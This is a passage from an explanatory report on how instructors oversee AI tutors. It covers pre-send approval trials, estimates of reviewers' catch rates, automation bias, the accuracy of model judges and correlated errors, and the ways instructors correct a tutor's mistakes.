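The 0.14% (five in 3,617) is thus a minimum for LearnLM in mid-2025. The true rate depends on what share of the errors the tutors caught, which the trial didn't measure. If they caught half, there were ten errors, or 0.28%, and if they caught one in five, there were 25, or 0.7%. Experienced maths teachers probably catch most wrong numbers in short messages, but people who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without checking it enough. The tutors found no harmful drafts, but they could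 have missed some of those too, although a tutor is less likely to overlook an abusive message than a wrong digit.

The researchers could fill this gap by having one person read all the approved drafts, which would take only 15 hours at 20 seconds per message. A random sample would also help, but it would have to be large. If a reader found no errors in a sample of 300, the error rate across all approved drafts would probably be below 1%, but that could still mean up to 27 errors.

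No More Marking estimates that even at a very low error rate, a student who used such a chatbot unsupervised in every maths lesson would meet about 12 errors a year. This assumes 50 messages per lesson, far more than students received in the trial, so the number would be lower for short chats like Eedi's. The estimate also uses the minimum error rate, so the number could be higher. The author notes that the trial can't show how such errors affect a student's understanding, because the tutors removed the ones they noticed.

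### What does approval cost?

The tutors liked working with LearnLM. In a survey after the trial, 14 of the 17 chose help supporting several students at once as its most useful feature. One said she was disappointed when a chat came without AI suggestions. Eedi's newsletter also mentions a small group of sceptics who worried about their future in the job.

The researchers couldn't measure how much time supervision saved because the tutors switched between the two kinds of chat within the same hour. Afterwards, they ran an informal test in which six tutors did their normal job while six others played students and started a new chat every minute. Each run ended when the tutor pressed a "help" button or left the chats idle for more than a minute.

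| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Chats at once when the run ended | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average length of a chat | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Estimated chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Estimated cost per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Tutors could handle about 50% more chats at once with LearnLM, but each chat took about 30% longer, so the gain in chats per hour was only 16%. Both hourly figures are probably too high. They hold only if a tutor can work all hour at the load that made her call for help and another student is always waiting. The difference between the two columns is also uncertain, because there were only a handful of tutors and pretend students.

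The tutor's time accounts for almost all of the cost. The researchers estimate LearnLM's share at £0.0037 per chat, less than 0.5% of the total. Approving every message is therefore somewhat cheaper than writing every message, but hundreds of times more expensive than letting the AI work alone. Any company that wants to reach more students has a strong reason to drop the approval step once it trusts the model.

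An ordinary teacher couldn't approve every message during a lesson. The 74 students in the tutoring group had 971 automatic chats over seven weeks, or nearly two per student in each weekly hour on the platform. At that rate, a class of 30 would start about 56 chats in an hour, while a tutor could manage 41 at most. The teacher would have a draft to approve every 8 to 16 seconds, which would leave no time to teach. Even a helper who did nothing else would fall behind. Hiring remote tutors would cost about £48 per lesson at the estimated rate.

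Homework is even harder to cover because students may need help at any hour. Groot told The 74 that Eedi's roughly 25 tutors, in several time zones, were available from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., and that wider access would take "an army of tutors". Eedi says it plans to let the AI run the chats and bring in a person only when software flags a chat that has gone off track. That would save most of the labour, but students would depend on the accuracy of the alerts.

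A teacher could approve messages more selectively. She might check every message in the first week of a new topic, or only messages to students who are likely to give up.

### Tutor CoPilot: the AI advises the tutor

A person can also control each message without reviewing every AI draft. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that offers suggestions to human tutors in live text chats. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button. The software then sends GPT-4 the lesson topic and up to ten recent messages, with names removed. The tutor sees three possible replies based on different teaching strategies, such as giving a hint or asking a simpler question, and can edit one, request another or ignore them all.

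The trial ran from March to May 2024 with FEV Tutor, a US tutoring company, and a school district in the southern United States. It covered 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 who were behind in maths. The researchers randomly gave about half of the tutors access to the tool. Students could take a short quiz at the end of each session, and had to pass it before moving to the next lesson. They passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had access, compared with 62% when the tutor didn't.

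Tutors used the tool in only 599 of the 2,014 sessions where they had access to it. Wang and colleagues estimate that the pass rate rose by 14 points in sessions where tutors used it. This estimate assumes that access and the extra training made no difference in sessions where tutors had the tool but didn't use it.

The gain was largest for the tutors the company had rated lowest, whose students' pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. This makes sense because weaker tutors have more to learn from good suggestions, but the pattern is less certain than the overall result. In the full analysis, the effect was about six points larger for the lowest-rated third of tutors than for the highest-rated third, with a standard error of 3.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

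The tool also slightly changed how tutors taught. Tutors with access had about 10% higher odds of asking students to explain their thinking in a given message, and about 9% lower odds of giving generic praise. In interviews, some tutors said the suggestions were "too smart" for the students' age and needed simplifying.

The tool had no significant effect on year-end test scores. The researchers had registered these scores as their main outcome but switched to the quizzes because students kept changing tutors and few spent much time with one who had the tool. They calculate that a full year of access might raise test scores by a very small amount, 0.024 standard deviations, and that a trial would need about 16,000 students to confirm it. The tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year, but a school still has to pay the tutors.

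A hurried supervisor in the LearnLM trial can send the AI's message by clicking "approve", whereas a hurried tutor using Tutor CoPilot can ignore the button and send their own words. This makes it harder for an unchecked AI error to reach the student, although a tutor can still send a suggestion without reading it closely. The drawback is that a person must lead every conversation. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, favours this arrangement, concluding that current research supports AI that helps human tutors rather than replacing them.

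Neither trial shows how students would have done with the AI alone. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes one programme as strengthening human instruction and the other as moving to replace it. But the LearnLM trial tested something closer to strengthening human instruction, since a qualified teacher was responsible for every message.

### AICoFe: the teacher assembles the feedback

Approval is easier when the student isn't waiting for a reply. *AICoFe* (Becerra, Palma and Cobos, 2026) describes a system at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid that helps teachers write feedback on students' oral presentations. Classmates and teachers score and comment on a presentation. Three models (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1) each turn the scores and comments into a draft covering strengths, weaknesses and next steps. The teacher picks sentences or paragraphs from the three drafts, edits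 them and sends the result to the student.

Choosing sentences takes more attention than clicking "approve" because the teacher has to compare the drafts and decide what to include. If one draft includes criticism of a student for speaking too fast and the others include praise for her pace, the teacher has a reason to check the video. The teacher also has to read three drafts instead of one. Becerra and colleagues expect using several models to reduce the risk that one model's mistakes reach students, but they don't test this. The three models work from the same comments and were trained on the same 50 examples of teacher-approved feedback, so they may share some mistakes.

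The system records how much text came from each model and how much the teacher changed. If a teacher changed a third of the text in October but almost none in May, the drafts may have improved, or she may have stopped reading them carefully. The log doesn't show which, but the drop is a reason for her to reread a few of the messages she sent.

In 2026 the university was using AICoFe with about 80 students and five teachers. In earlier evaluations, students rated the feedback coherent and useful. The researchers still planned to compare it with feedback that teachers write by hand and to find out whether students' presentations improve.

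## How many errors does reviewing the logs afterwards catch?

A falling edit rate can mean better drafts or less careful reading. Log review has the same problem, because an instructor who finds few errors can't tell from that number how many she missed. What she needs to know is her catch rate:

catch rate = errors found / (errors found + errors missed)

Suppose two instructors each read 1,000 replies from an AI tutor and find nine errors. If one tutor made ten errors and the other made 60, the first instructor caught 90% of them and the second caught 15%. Under pre-send review, both would have an edit rate of 0.9%.

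A quiet dashboard doesn't measure the catch rate either, because a wrong answer such as Lena's 1.96 may set off no alert.

Even a professional's decision to use a draft is weak evidence that it is correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. Drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for drafts they discarded. The clinicians tended to pick the better drafts, but many of those still contained errors, some of which the clinicians may have fixed before sending.

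### Planted errors and second readers

An instructor can measure her catch rate by having a colleague plant errors in the replies she reviews. The colleague copies some real replies from the log, puts an error in each copy and mixes the copies in with the rest. No student sees them. If the instructor finds 12 of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is 60%, though with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%.

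The planted errors need to resemble the tutor's real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A tutor makes this kind of error when it gives Lena a correct formula without saying that it applies only if the population standard deviation is known. An instructor who plants only wrong numbers won't learn how often she misses such omissions.

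The other way to estimate the catch rate is to have a second person reread a random sample of the replies that the instructor passed. Say she reads 1,000 replies, finds errors in 50 and passes the other 950. A colleague rereads 200 of those 950 and finds four errors, which suggests about 19 in all 950. Her estimated catch rate is 50 out of 69, or 72%. Because this estimate relies on only four errors, the true rate could be as low as 51% or as high as 91%. The colleague will probably miss some errors too, which makes the estimate too high. He should not know which replies she passed, so it helps to mix in some that she marked as wrong.

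Checking only the replies that someone has flagged doesn't show how many errors were missed. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), people examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers, and confirmed 263 of them (83%). When the researchers planted 90 mistakes, the same checker found only 60% of them. An instructor who saw only that most flags were right might easily overestimate the share of errors the checker was finding.

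### How many messages does an instructor have to read?

If a share p of the tutor's messages are wrong, a message picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n such messages are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The British school trial found five errors in 3,617 LearnLM drafts. At that rate, an instructor who reads 100 messages has a 13% chance of coming across an error, and needs to read about 2,170 for a 95% chance.

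| Share of messages with an error | Chance of meeting one in 100 messages | Messages needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (LearnLM's minimum, 2025) | 13% | about 2,170 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 5% | 99% | 59 |

If an instructor reads n random messages and finds no errors, she can use the same formula to put an upper limit on the error rate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below that. After 100 messages without an error, the limit is about 3%, so a log of 1,200 replies could still contain about 36 errors.

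These figures assume that she recognises every error she reads. If she recognises only half, the limit doubles to 6/n, and 300 clean messages rule out only error rates above 2%. The messages also need to come from different chats, because a tutor that has misunderstood a student may be wrong several times in a row. Three hundred messages from 30 long chats are therefore weaker evidence than 300 from separate chats.

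Errors can also cluster in particular exercises. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) gave a language model the instructors' correct answers and had it write feedback on a mock statistics exam. Of the 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (7%) still contained errors. Thirteen of the 38 tasks had no errors, while some of the others had a disproportionate number. An instructor should therefore review a few messages from every exercise, since a sample from only the week's most popular exercise could miss the problem.

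### What do teachers and tutors miss?

Automation bias can make a reviewer pass errors that she would otherwise notice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list showing which were correct, and an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, and the others saw one, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

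The teachers could have found the fair mark by counting, but the marks they gave were 1.4 to 1.9 points away from it on average. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger (0.30 points, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) for teachers who thought the mark came from an AI. When the original mark was too generous, this belief made no clear difference.

The AI label was therefore a small part of the problem. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark also ended up far from the fair one, probably because people tend to stay close to any mark suggested to them. Some may have wanted to reward effort, or hurried through a survey that earned only a 50-cent donation to charity. Still, an instructor who reads a tutor's assessment of a student's work before forming her own may be influenced in the same way.

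Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to log review in *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether tutors' replies praised a student effectively, for instance by recognising effort instead of just saying "good job". In some rounds participants judged alone, and in others they saw GPT-4's verdict, sometimes with its reasoning. The researchers chose the replies so that GPT-4 was wrong 20% of the time.

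| What participants saw | Trained tutors wrong when GPT-4 was wrong | Others wrong when GPT-4 was wrong | Trained tutors' time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 52% | 54% | 6.7 seconds |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 5.9 seconds |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 75% | 80% | 10.3 seconds |

GPT-4's wrong verdicts misled people, and misled them more when a written explanation was added, even though people then spent longer on each reply. Most of the wrong verdicts in this experiment rejected good praise, so the figures mainly measure how often people rejected a good reply, not how often they accepted a bad one.

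The trained tutors judged 71% of replies correctly, compared with 75% for the other participants and 80% for the AI alone. They resisted wrong verdicts better than the other participants did, but they also rejected more of the correct ones. In the Greek experiment, the extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. These group differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to think that instructors who are comfortable with AI will catch more of its errors.

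The closest test using planted errors in AI-written messages comes from medicine. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal properly with each error, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. They sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. An instructor checking statistics answers may do better because many statistics questions have a single correct number, but the doctors were also experts in their subject.

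Reviewers' impressions are a poor guide to how many errors they catch, because they can't report errors they didn't notice. In the same simulation, 75% of the doctors found the drafts safe. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), 11 teaching assistants reviewed AI suggestions for feedback on economics essays and said the AI's mistakes were easy to detect and correct. They could be right, because the software highlighted the relevant sentences of the essay and left the final feedback box empty, so nobody could send a suggestion by default.

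Fluent writing may make errors harder to see. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) argues this about explanations of English grammar but doesn't measure it. A related experiment, *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), asked 273 trainee teachers to guess whether an expert, a fellow student or a language model had written a piece of feedback. Their guesses were related to the feedback's length but not its quality. This suggests that readers rely on surface features when they judge a text, but it doesn't show that they miss more errors when the text is fluent.

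Neither Goulas and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested time pressure, which could make an instructor rely on the AI more. A reviewer's expectations may also matter, but the evidence here comes from an AI reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial summaries and could look up the original figures one line at a time. The higher the true error rate it was given, the more it checked. People may do the same. An instructor who believes that her AI tutor is rarely wrong has less reason to check and could miss more of its errors.

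Warning people that an AI could be wrong can make them more alert to its errors. In the experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who weren't. The participants weren't teachers, and noticing some errors is much easier than finding most of them.

### Choosing which chats to read

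An instructor who can read only a tenth of the log has several ways to choose that tenth.

| Method | What it is good for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Estimating how often the tutor is wrong | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
| Student flags | Replies that conflict with what a student already knows | Errors that sound right to a beginner |
| Keyword alerts | Unsafe language and mistakes the instructor already knows about | Any error nobody thought to list |
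| Disagreement between models | Questions on which models give different answers | Errors that the models share |
| A second model as judge | Statements it can check against a source | Omissions, and errors it would make itself |

Student flags take little time to check, but there are few of them because students seldom notice a tutor's errors. Signs of confusion are more common, and software can detect them fairly reliably. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* examined 1,718 tutor replies to students who had expressed confusion. The student's next message was confused too in 26% of cases and showed understanding in only 12%. An instructor could start with chats in which a student is confused twice in a row. This is a good way to find poor explanations, but it would have missed Lena's chat because she was satisfied with her answer.

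A disagreement check gives the student's question to a second model and flags the chat if its answer differs from the tutor's. A judge model instead assesses whether the tutor's reply is acceptable. Both methods can cover the whole log overnight, which no person can do, so they are the main candidates for selecting which chats instructors should review.

Reading some chats that the filter didn't flag is worthwhile, whichever filter an instructor uses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food benefit payments in the United States. When officials reviewed only the cases an AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors, even if the AI flagged every detectable error. When officials also reviewed other cases in the ordinary way, 25 met the target with an AI that flagged only 60% of detectable errors. The simulation's numbers don't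 apply to courses, but ordinary reading can also find errors in chats that the filter can't detect.

### How accurate are model judges?

AI models that judge tutor replies often agree with people, but their overall accuracy can be much higher than the share of ineffective replies they catch. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 216 replies before using it in their experiment. It judged 88% of them correctly, while labelling every reply effective would have been correct for 72%. Their figures imply that it caught about 43 of the 61 ineffective replies, or 70%, and wrongly rejected about seven of the 155 effective ones.

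The results of the BEA competition look similar. Kochmar and colleagues report that the best programs in 2025 matched the human label for whether the tutor had recognised the student's mistake in 88% of replies. Always answering "yes" would have matched it in 74%. For whether the tutor had correctly located the mistake, the best programs matched the label in 77% of replies, compared with 58% for always answering "yes".

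Agreement also depends on what the judge has to decide. In *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a model judge and human annotators rated 180 tutor messages. Their agreement was 0.94 out of 1 on whether the tutor recognised a mistake, 0.87 on whether it gave away the answer and 0.79 on whether it broke the task into steps. The annotators had refined their rubrics on these messages, so agreement on new ones may be lower.

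Lee and colleagues report a more favourable result: their GPT-5-mini judge disagreed with the human consensus on only three of 100 maths tutoring dialogues. In two of the three, it passed a student who still had a misconception. One student had applied the rule √a × √b = √(ab) to negative numbers, and the judge took an attempt to compare methods as a sign of understanding.

These tests cover teaching quality and students' understanding. The closest measurements for false statements come from tests with errors planted in research papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of different severity in astrophysics and machine learning papers. The best AI reviewers found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while two open models built for reviewing papers found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. An instructor therefore can't assume that an AI judge works just because a similar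 product did well elsewhere.

LLM judges are particularly weak at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared correct medical notes with copies that each contained one error, and measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score. Guessing would give a result of 0.5. Eight judge designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when the researchers had added or changed something, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when they had removed a fact. Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem, probably because an omission leaves no text for the model to examine.

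Having the model list the facts that should be in the note and then check for each one helped, but the two versions of this method still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. They also wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the correct notes. For a tutor, an instructor could write the list herself. For confidence intervals, it might include "says which standard deviation the student has" and "gives the degrees of freedom".

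Having a language model reason step by step about every reply can be slow. Jain and Rengarajan had programs that need less computation label the clear cases, and sent only the uncertain ones to the language model. This processed replies 2.4 times as fast as using the language model for all of them. But if one of these programs is confident and wrong, the better judge is never used on that reply.

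### Why can two models miss the same error?

Suppose a judge model answers 90% of statistics questions correctly. If its mistakes were unrelated to the tutor's, it would repeat the tutor's mistake at most one time in ten and could catch nearly all of the tutor's errors. But if both models learned from similar text, they may make the same mistakes. Textbooks and websites pair "95% confidence interval" with 1.96 so often that the judge could easily approve the answer Lena got. It could miss half of this tutor's errors and still be right about 90% of questions overall.

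Researchers have found that language models make overlapping mistakes on general tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. A better judge will therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes the tutor also makes.

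Using a different type of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make rubric decisions. The two types tended to be wrong about the same texts, so passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. The study did not establish whether the shared errors came from shared training, overly literal reading or disagreements among the human raters.

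However, AI reviewers don't all catch the same errors. In Litvak's test, pooling all the AI reviewers' findings raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, so a second AI reviewer can add a good deal. It also adds false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

The same cases can also be hard for both people and models. When Chen and colleagues' trained tutors judged replies without seeing an AI verdict, they misjudged 52% of the replies that GPT-4 misjudged, but only 25% of those it judged correctly. An instructor who reads only the replies that an AI judge flags will miss the errors it doesn't flag, though she would have missed some of these even if she had read every reply.

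Using a judge from a different developer can reduce the overlap, as can giving it material that the tutor didn't have, such as a table of the t distribution. The software can also ask the judge about a claim and its opposite, a method from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). If the judge accepts both "the multiplier should be 1.96" and "the multiplier should not be 1.96", it must be wrong about one of them, and a person should check. This doesn't catch a judge that is consistently wrong, so a person should also read some logs chosen at random.

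### A weekly review for 300 students

In a hypothetical statistics course with 300 students, 150 of them have two chats each in a typical week. The tutor replies four times per chat, which adds 1,200 replies to the log. If 2% of replies contain a factual error, 24 of that week's replies do. The assumed 2% rate is between LearnLM's minimum of 0.14% and the 7% in the mock statistics exam.

Assume also that the judge flags 60% of the wrong replies and 5% of the right ones, and that students flag one wrong reply and nine right ones. The instructor takes a minute to check a flagged reply and 30 seconds per reply when she reads a whole chat. She recognises 70% of the errors she sees.

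| Weekly task | Replies | Minutes | Additional errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the judge's flags | 73 | 73 | 10.1 |
| Read 15 whole chats picked at random | 60 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Check students' flags | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Check planted errors, mixed in with the rest | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 148 | 118 | 10.7 |

In about two hours, she catches 11 of the 24 errors, or 45%. Reading chats at random for the same two hours would cover 240 replies and catch about three errors. Reading the whole log would take ten hours and catch about 17.

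The random chats add little to the week's total, but they let her check the judge. Over a 12-week term she reads 720 randomly chosen replies, which should contain about 14 errors, and she recognises about ten. She can look up how many of those ten the judge had flagged. Six would fit the assumed 60%, while one or two would be a good reason to replace the judge. Reading whole chats also lets her notice poor teaching that she would miss by checking single replies.

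The planted errors test how many wrong replies the instructor recognizes. Before term, a human assistant spends about three hours making 60 wrong replies, including some omissions, and runs them through the judge to see how many it flags. He then adds five a week to the replies the instructor reads. If she finds 42 of the 60 by the end of term, her recognition rate is 70%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points.

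The instructor could easily catch fewer than 45% of the errors under this plan. If the judge gets wrong most of the same things as the tutor and flags only 20% of the wrong replies, she catches about five errors a week. She also catches about five if the judge works as assumed but she recognises only 30% of errors, roughly the rate among the doctors. If the tutor is as accurate as LearnLM's minimum rate suggests, it makes fewer than two errors a week, and she catches about one every ten days while still spending an hour a week on false alarms. In that case she could set the judge to flag fewer replies.

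The review takes her about 24 hours over the term, plus three hours of the assistant's time. She shouldn't count on getting much faster. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* reported in December 2026 that seven maths teachers who used ChatGPT to personalise word problems still needed as much effort to adapt its output after three years, even with training.

When she finds one error, she can search for others like it. After finding the wrong multiplier in Lena's chat, she can search the week's log for "1.96" and check the other chats about confidence intervals. Some of those answers will be correct, but she will find the students who got the same wrong answer much faster than by waiting for a flag on each chat.

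## How do instructors' corrections change what the tutor says next?

After an instructor finds the wrong multiplier in Lena's chat, the tutor may still give it to the next student, because a language model doesn't normally learn from a chat after it ends. The instructor can respond in five ways.

| Route | When it takes effect | Whose answers change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the single answer | When the instructor replies | Lena's, or those of everyone who reads the thread on a forum | The correction is wrong too |
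| Edit the system prompt | From the next message | Every student's, on any topic the new wording touches | New errors on other questions |
| Change the course materials | Once the software has processed the new file | Students whose questions lead to that passage | Old copies stay in use |
| Add an approved answer | Once the software has stored it | Students who ask something similar | The software gives it to the wrong question |
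| Retrain the model | After training and testing, so days at best | Potentially everyone's | The model gets worse at other things |

### Correcting the single answer

The quickest way to help Lena is to send her the right multiplier, 2.20. *Closing the Loop* (Phung, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for sending such replies in an online data science course at the University of Michigan. Students could ask GPT-4o for hints while they programmed. A student who rated a hint unhelpful could pass the problem to an instructor, who saw the student's code and comments and the failed hint. The software emailed the student when the instructor replied.

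Students rated 146 of the 673 hints unhelpful but forwarded only 16 to the instructor. They waited 13.5 hours on average for a reply, mostly because the instructor was offline, and in a quarter of the cases they had solved the problem before it came. One of the researchers, an experienced Python teacher, judged only seven of the instructor's 16 replies good enough. Six of the seven replies that followed an incorrect hint were inadequate. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that questions a model gets wrong can be hard for people too. An instructor who corrects Lena in a hurry could easily send her 2.18, the multiplier for 12 degrees of freedom instead of 11.

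Students can sometimes correct the tutor themselves. *Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the ChatGPT-based version of Georgia Tech's course assistant. The assistant told a student that RPM, the name of a course project, stood for "Resource Planning and Management". The student objected, and it replied correctly that RPM stood for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a kind of puzzle test. The objection worked because the model receives the earlier messages in a chat along with each new one. The next student's chat starts without those messages, so the mistake can return.

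### Editing the system prompt

An instructor can change what the tutor tells the next student by adding a rule to the system prompt. In LLteacher, the homework tool for statistics courses, she does this on a configuration page without programming. She can also write guidance for a single assignment in the field for its solution. In one of Furfaro and Mosciatti's examples, that field holds instructions for leading students to discover the bootstrap, a way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data.

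The choice between these two places matters for Lena's error. If the instructor added "use the t distribution for confidence intervals" to the base prompt, which applies to every assignment, Lena's classmates would get 2.20 from the next message on. But a student whose exercise states the population standard deviation, and who therefore needs 1.96, might get the wrong number. A better rule would have the tutor first ask where the standard deviation came from. Furfaro and Mosciatti imagine a similar exchange, in which a student uses a normal approximation for a proportion with only 20 observations and the tutor asks whether the approximation's assumptions hold. When they described LLteacher, they had tried it only in simulated chats.

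The model may also fail to follow the rule. Nine of the 25 instructors Li and colleagues interviewed described technical difficulties and continual adjustments, including trouble controlling the AI's replies. Another instructor in their trial never released a tutor because its answers weren't accurate enough in testing and there was no time to refine it. Switching the tutor's mode, as in *ClassAid*, is as fast as editing a prompt but wouldn't correct the multiplier.

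### Changing the course materials

Lena's tutor took 1.96 from a handout that was correct about a different case. Rewriting the handout fixes the cause of the error and also helps students who read it themselves. Jill Watson, as Taneja and colleagues describe it, depends on this kind of correction to its source documents. It runs on GPT-3.5 with no training on the course, answers content questions from documents the instructor has checked, and cites the page.

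The best place for a correction depends on how the software divides the documents. Jill Watson splits each page into overlapping passages of at least 500 characters, or roughly 90 to 100 words, and gives the model five passages at a time. A warning at the top of a handout may therefore be missing from the passage that contains 1.96. The instructor should put the condition beside the number: "If you know the population standard deviation, multiply by 1.96. If you estimated it from your data, use the t table." Someone then has to run the new file through the software, because Jill Watson processes its documents only once, during setup.

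Better documents can't fix every mistake. Jill Watson passed on 76.7% of 150 test questions that students wrote for an AI course. In about 20 of the 35 failures, the people marking the answers suspected that it had retrieved irrelevant text, so the right passage may already have been in its documents. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes CourseChat, a tutor at the Dhillon School of Business. CourseChat's developers warn that adding documents doesn't by itself ensure better answers, and they recommend evaluating the whole process together, from extracting the text to explaining it. They also mention the work of keeping copies of course materials consistent. If last year's slides still give 1.96 without the condition, the tutor may go on retrieving them.

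### Adding approved answers

The instructor can also write the answer herself and have the software reuse it. The first Jill Watson worked this way in 2016. According to *AI-Powered Learning*, it sorted each new forum question into a category, looked up an answer from an earlier semester of the same course and posted it only if its confidence was above 97%. In spring 2017 it answered about a fifth of the questions, and about 80% of its answers were correct. Because it reused old answers, many of the errors were probably good answers matched to the wrong question.

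Lena's multiplier could easily cause this kind of error. If the instructor stores "2.20" as the answer to "What do I multiply the standard error by?", it will be wrong for any student who doesn't have twelve values. The approved answer should state the rule and give 2.20 as an example. The instructor also has to review the stored answers each term, because deadlines and notation change.

Georgia Tech later dropped the stored pairs and had Jill Watson answer from the syllabus. *Agent Smith* (2021) describes a program of the same name that trained a separate copy of Jill Watson for each course, which took about 25 hours of human work. The ChatGPT version did not need this training.

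### Retraining the model on past answers

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, fine-tuned a model on its own instructor's answers, which means it continued training a finished model on those answers so that the model would answer more like them. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* describes how the university did this for a Calculus I course with about 600 students.

The course website has a discussion space beside every paragraph and exercise, and students had posted more than 3,000 questions there in two semesters. The instructor had written or checked every answer. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 2,738 exchanges. They set aside 150 for testing and used the other 2,588 to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family.

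The instructor's answers were often short, so the researchers had another language model write two expanded versions of each. They checked 200 of the 5,176 expanded answers by hand. One expanded answer printed in the paper contains an error that wasn't in the instructor's original. It gives the smallest value of the sequence aₙ = (−1)ⁿ + 1/n as a₁ = −1, but a₁ is 0, and the odd-numbered terms approach −1 without reaching it.

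Five calculus instructors judged the fine-tuned model's answers to the 150 test questions. They rated 75.3% fully correct and 12% mostly correct, which leaves about one in eight incorrect. Only 44.7% fully matched what the student seemed to want, such as a hint instead of a long explanation. The judges preferred the course instructor's answer in 64% of cases. They also said the model's errors tended to be subtle, which made them hard for a student working alone to detect.

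Fine-tuning made the model worse at mathematics in general. Its score on 900 university-level problems fell from 54% to 46%. A second model, from the Qwen family, fell from 83% to 56% on a standard set of 500 problems. The course instructor still found the fine-tuned models more consistent on the course's own questions.

Retraining is a poor way to fix a single error like Lena's. One corrected chat among 2,588 examples would probably change little, and the model would need testing to see whether it had. The training run took about three hours on 16 specialised processors, but the instructor needed about 3.5 hours to judge each base model's answers to 40 questions. Retraining makes more sense between terms, for lasting features such as a course's notation and style.

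### A semester on the EPFL forum

The researchers put the model on the course forum in autumn 2025. Its answers appeared almost at once, labeled as a model's, and the instructor reviewed each one within 24 hours. The paper reports the instructor's actions as percentages. The numbers below are based on the assumption that these percentages cover all 569 questions students had asked by 25 November.

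| Instructor's action | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed unchanged | 26.3% | 150 |
| Edited and endorsed | 1.4% | 8 |
| Kept, with a comment added | 27.6% | 157 |
| Deleted | 44.7% | 254 |

The instructor rarely edited answers because editing often took more effort than adding a comment or writing a new reply. Most deleted answers were factually sound, but the instructor said they were typically too complex or answered a different question from the one the student meant. This helps explain why the instructor approved only 26% of the model's forum answers unchanged, even though the model was fully correct on 75% of test questions. Many students also posted photos of their notes, which the system at first couldn't convert to text.

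Endorsing or deleting an answer changed what students could read in that thread, but not how the model would answer the next question. Changes to the model's answers came from weekly meetings between the instructor and the researchers. The meetings led to a step that converts photos to text and a second model that sorts questions into types, such as requests for a hint or for a check of an answer. Each type has its own prompt, which the instructor could adjust. This limits side effects, because a new rule about hints doesn't change the other prompts.

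The paper doesn't show whether the changes worked. The share of answers the instructor kept varied from day to day, and the researchers don't compare it before and after each change. They also don't report retraining the model on the autumn's comments and deletions, which could have served as new examples.

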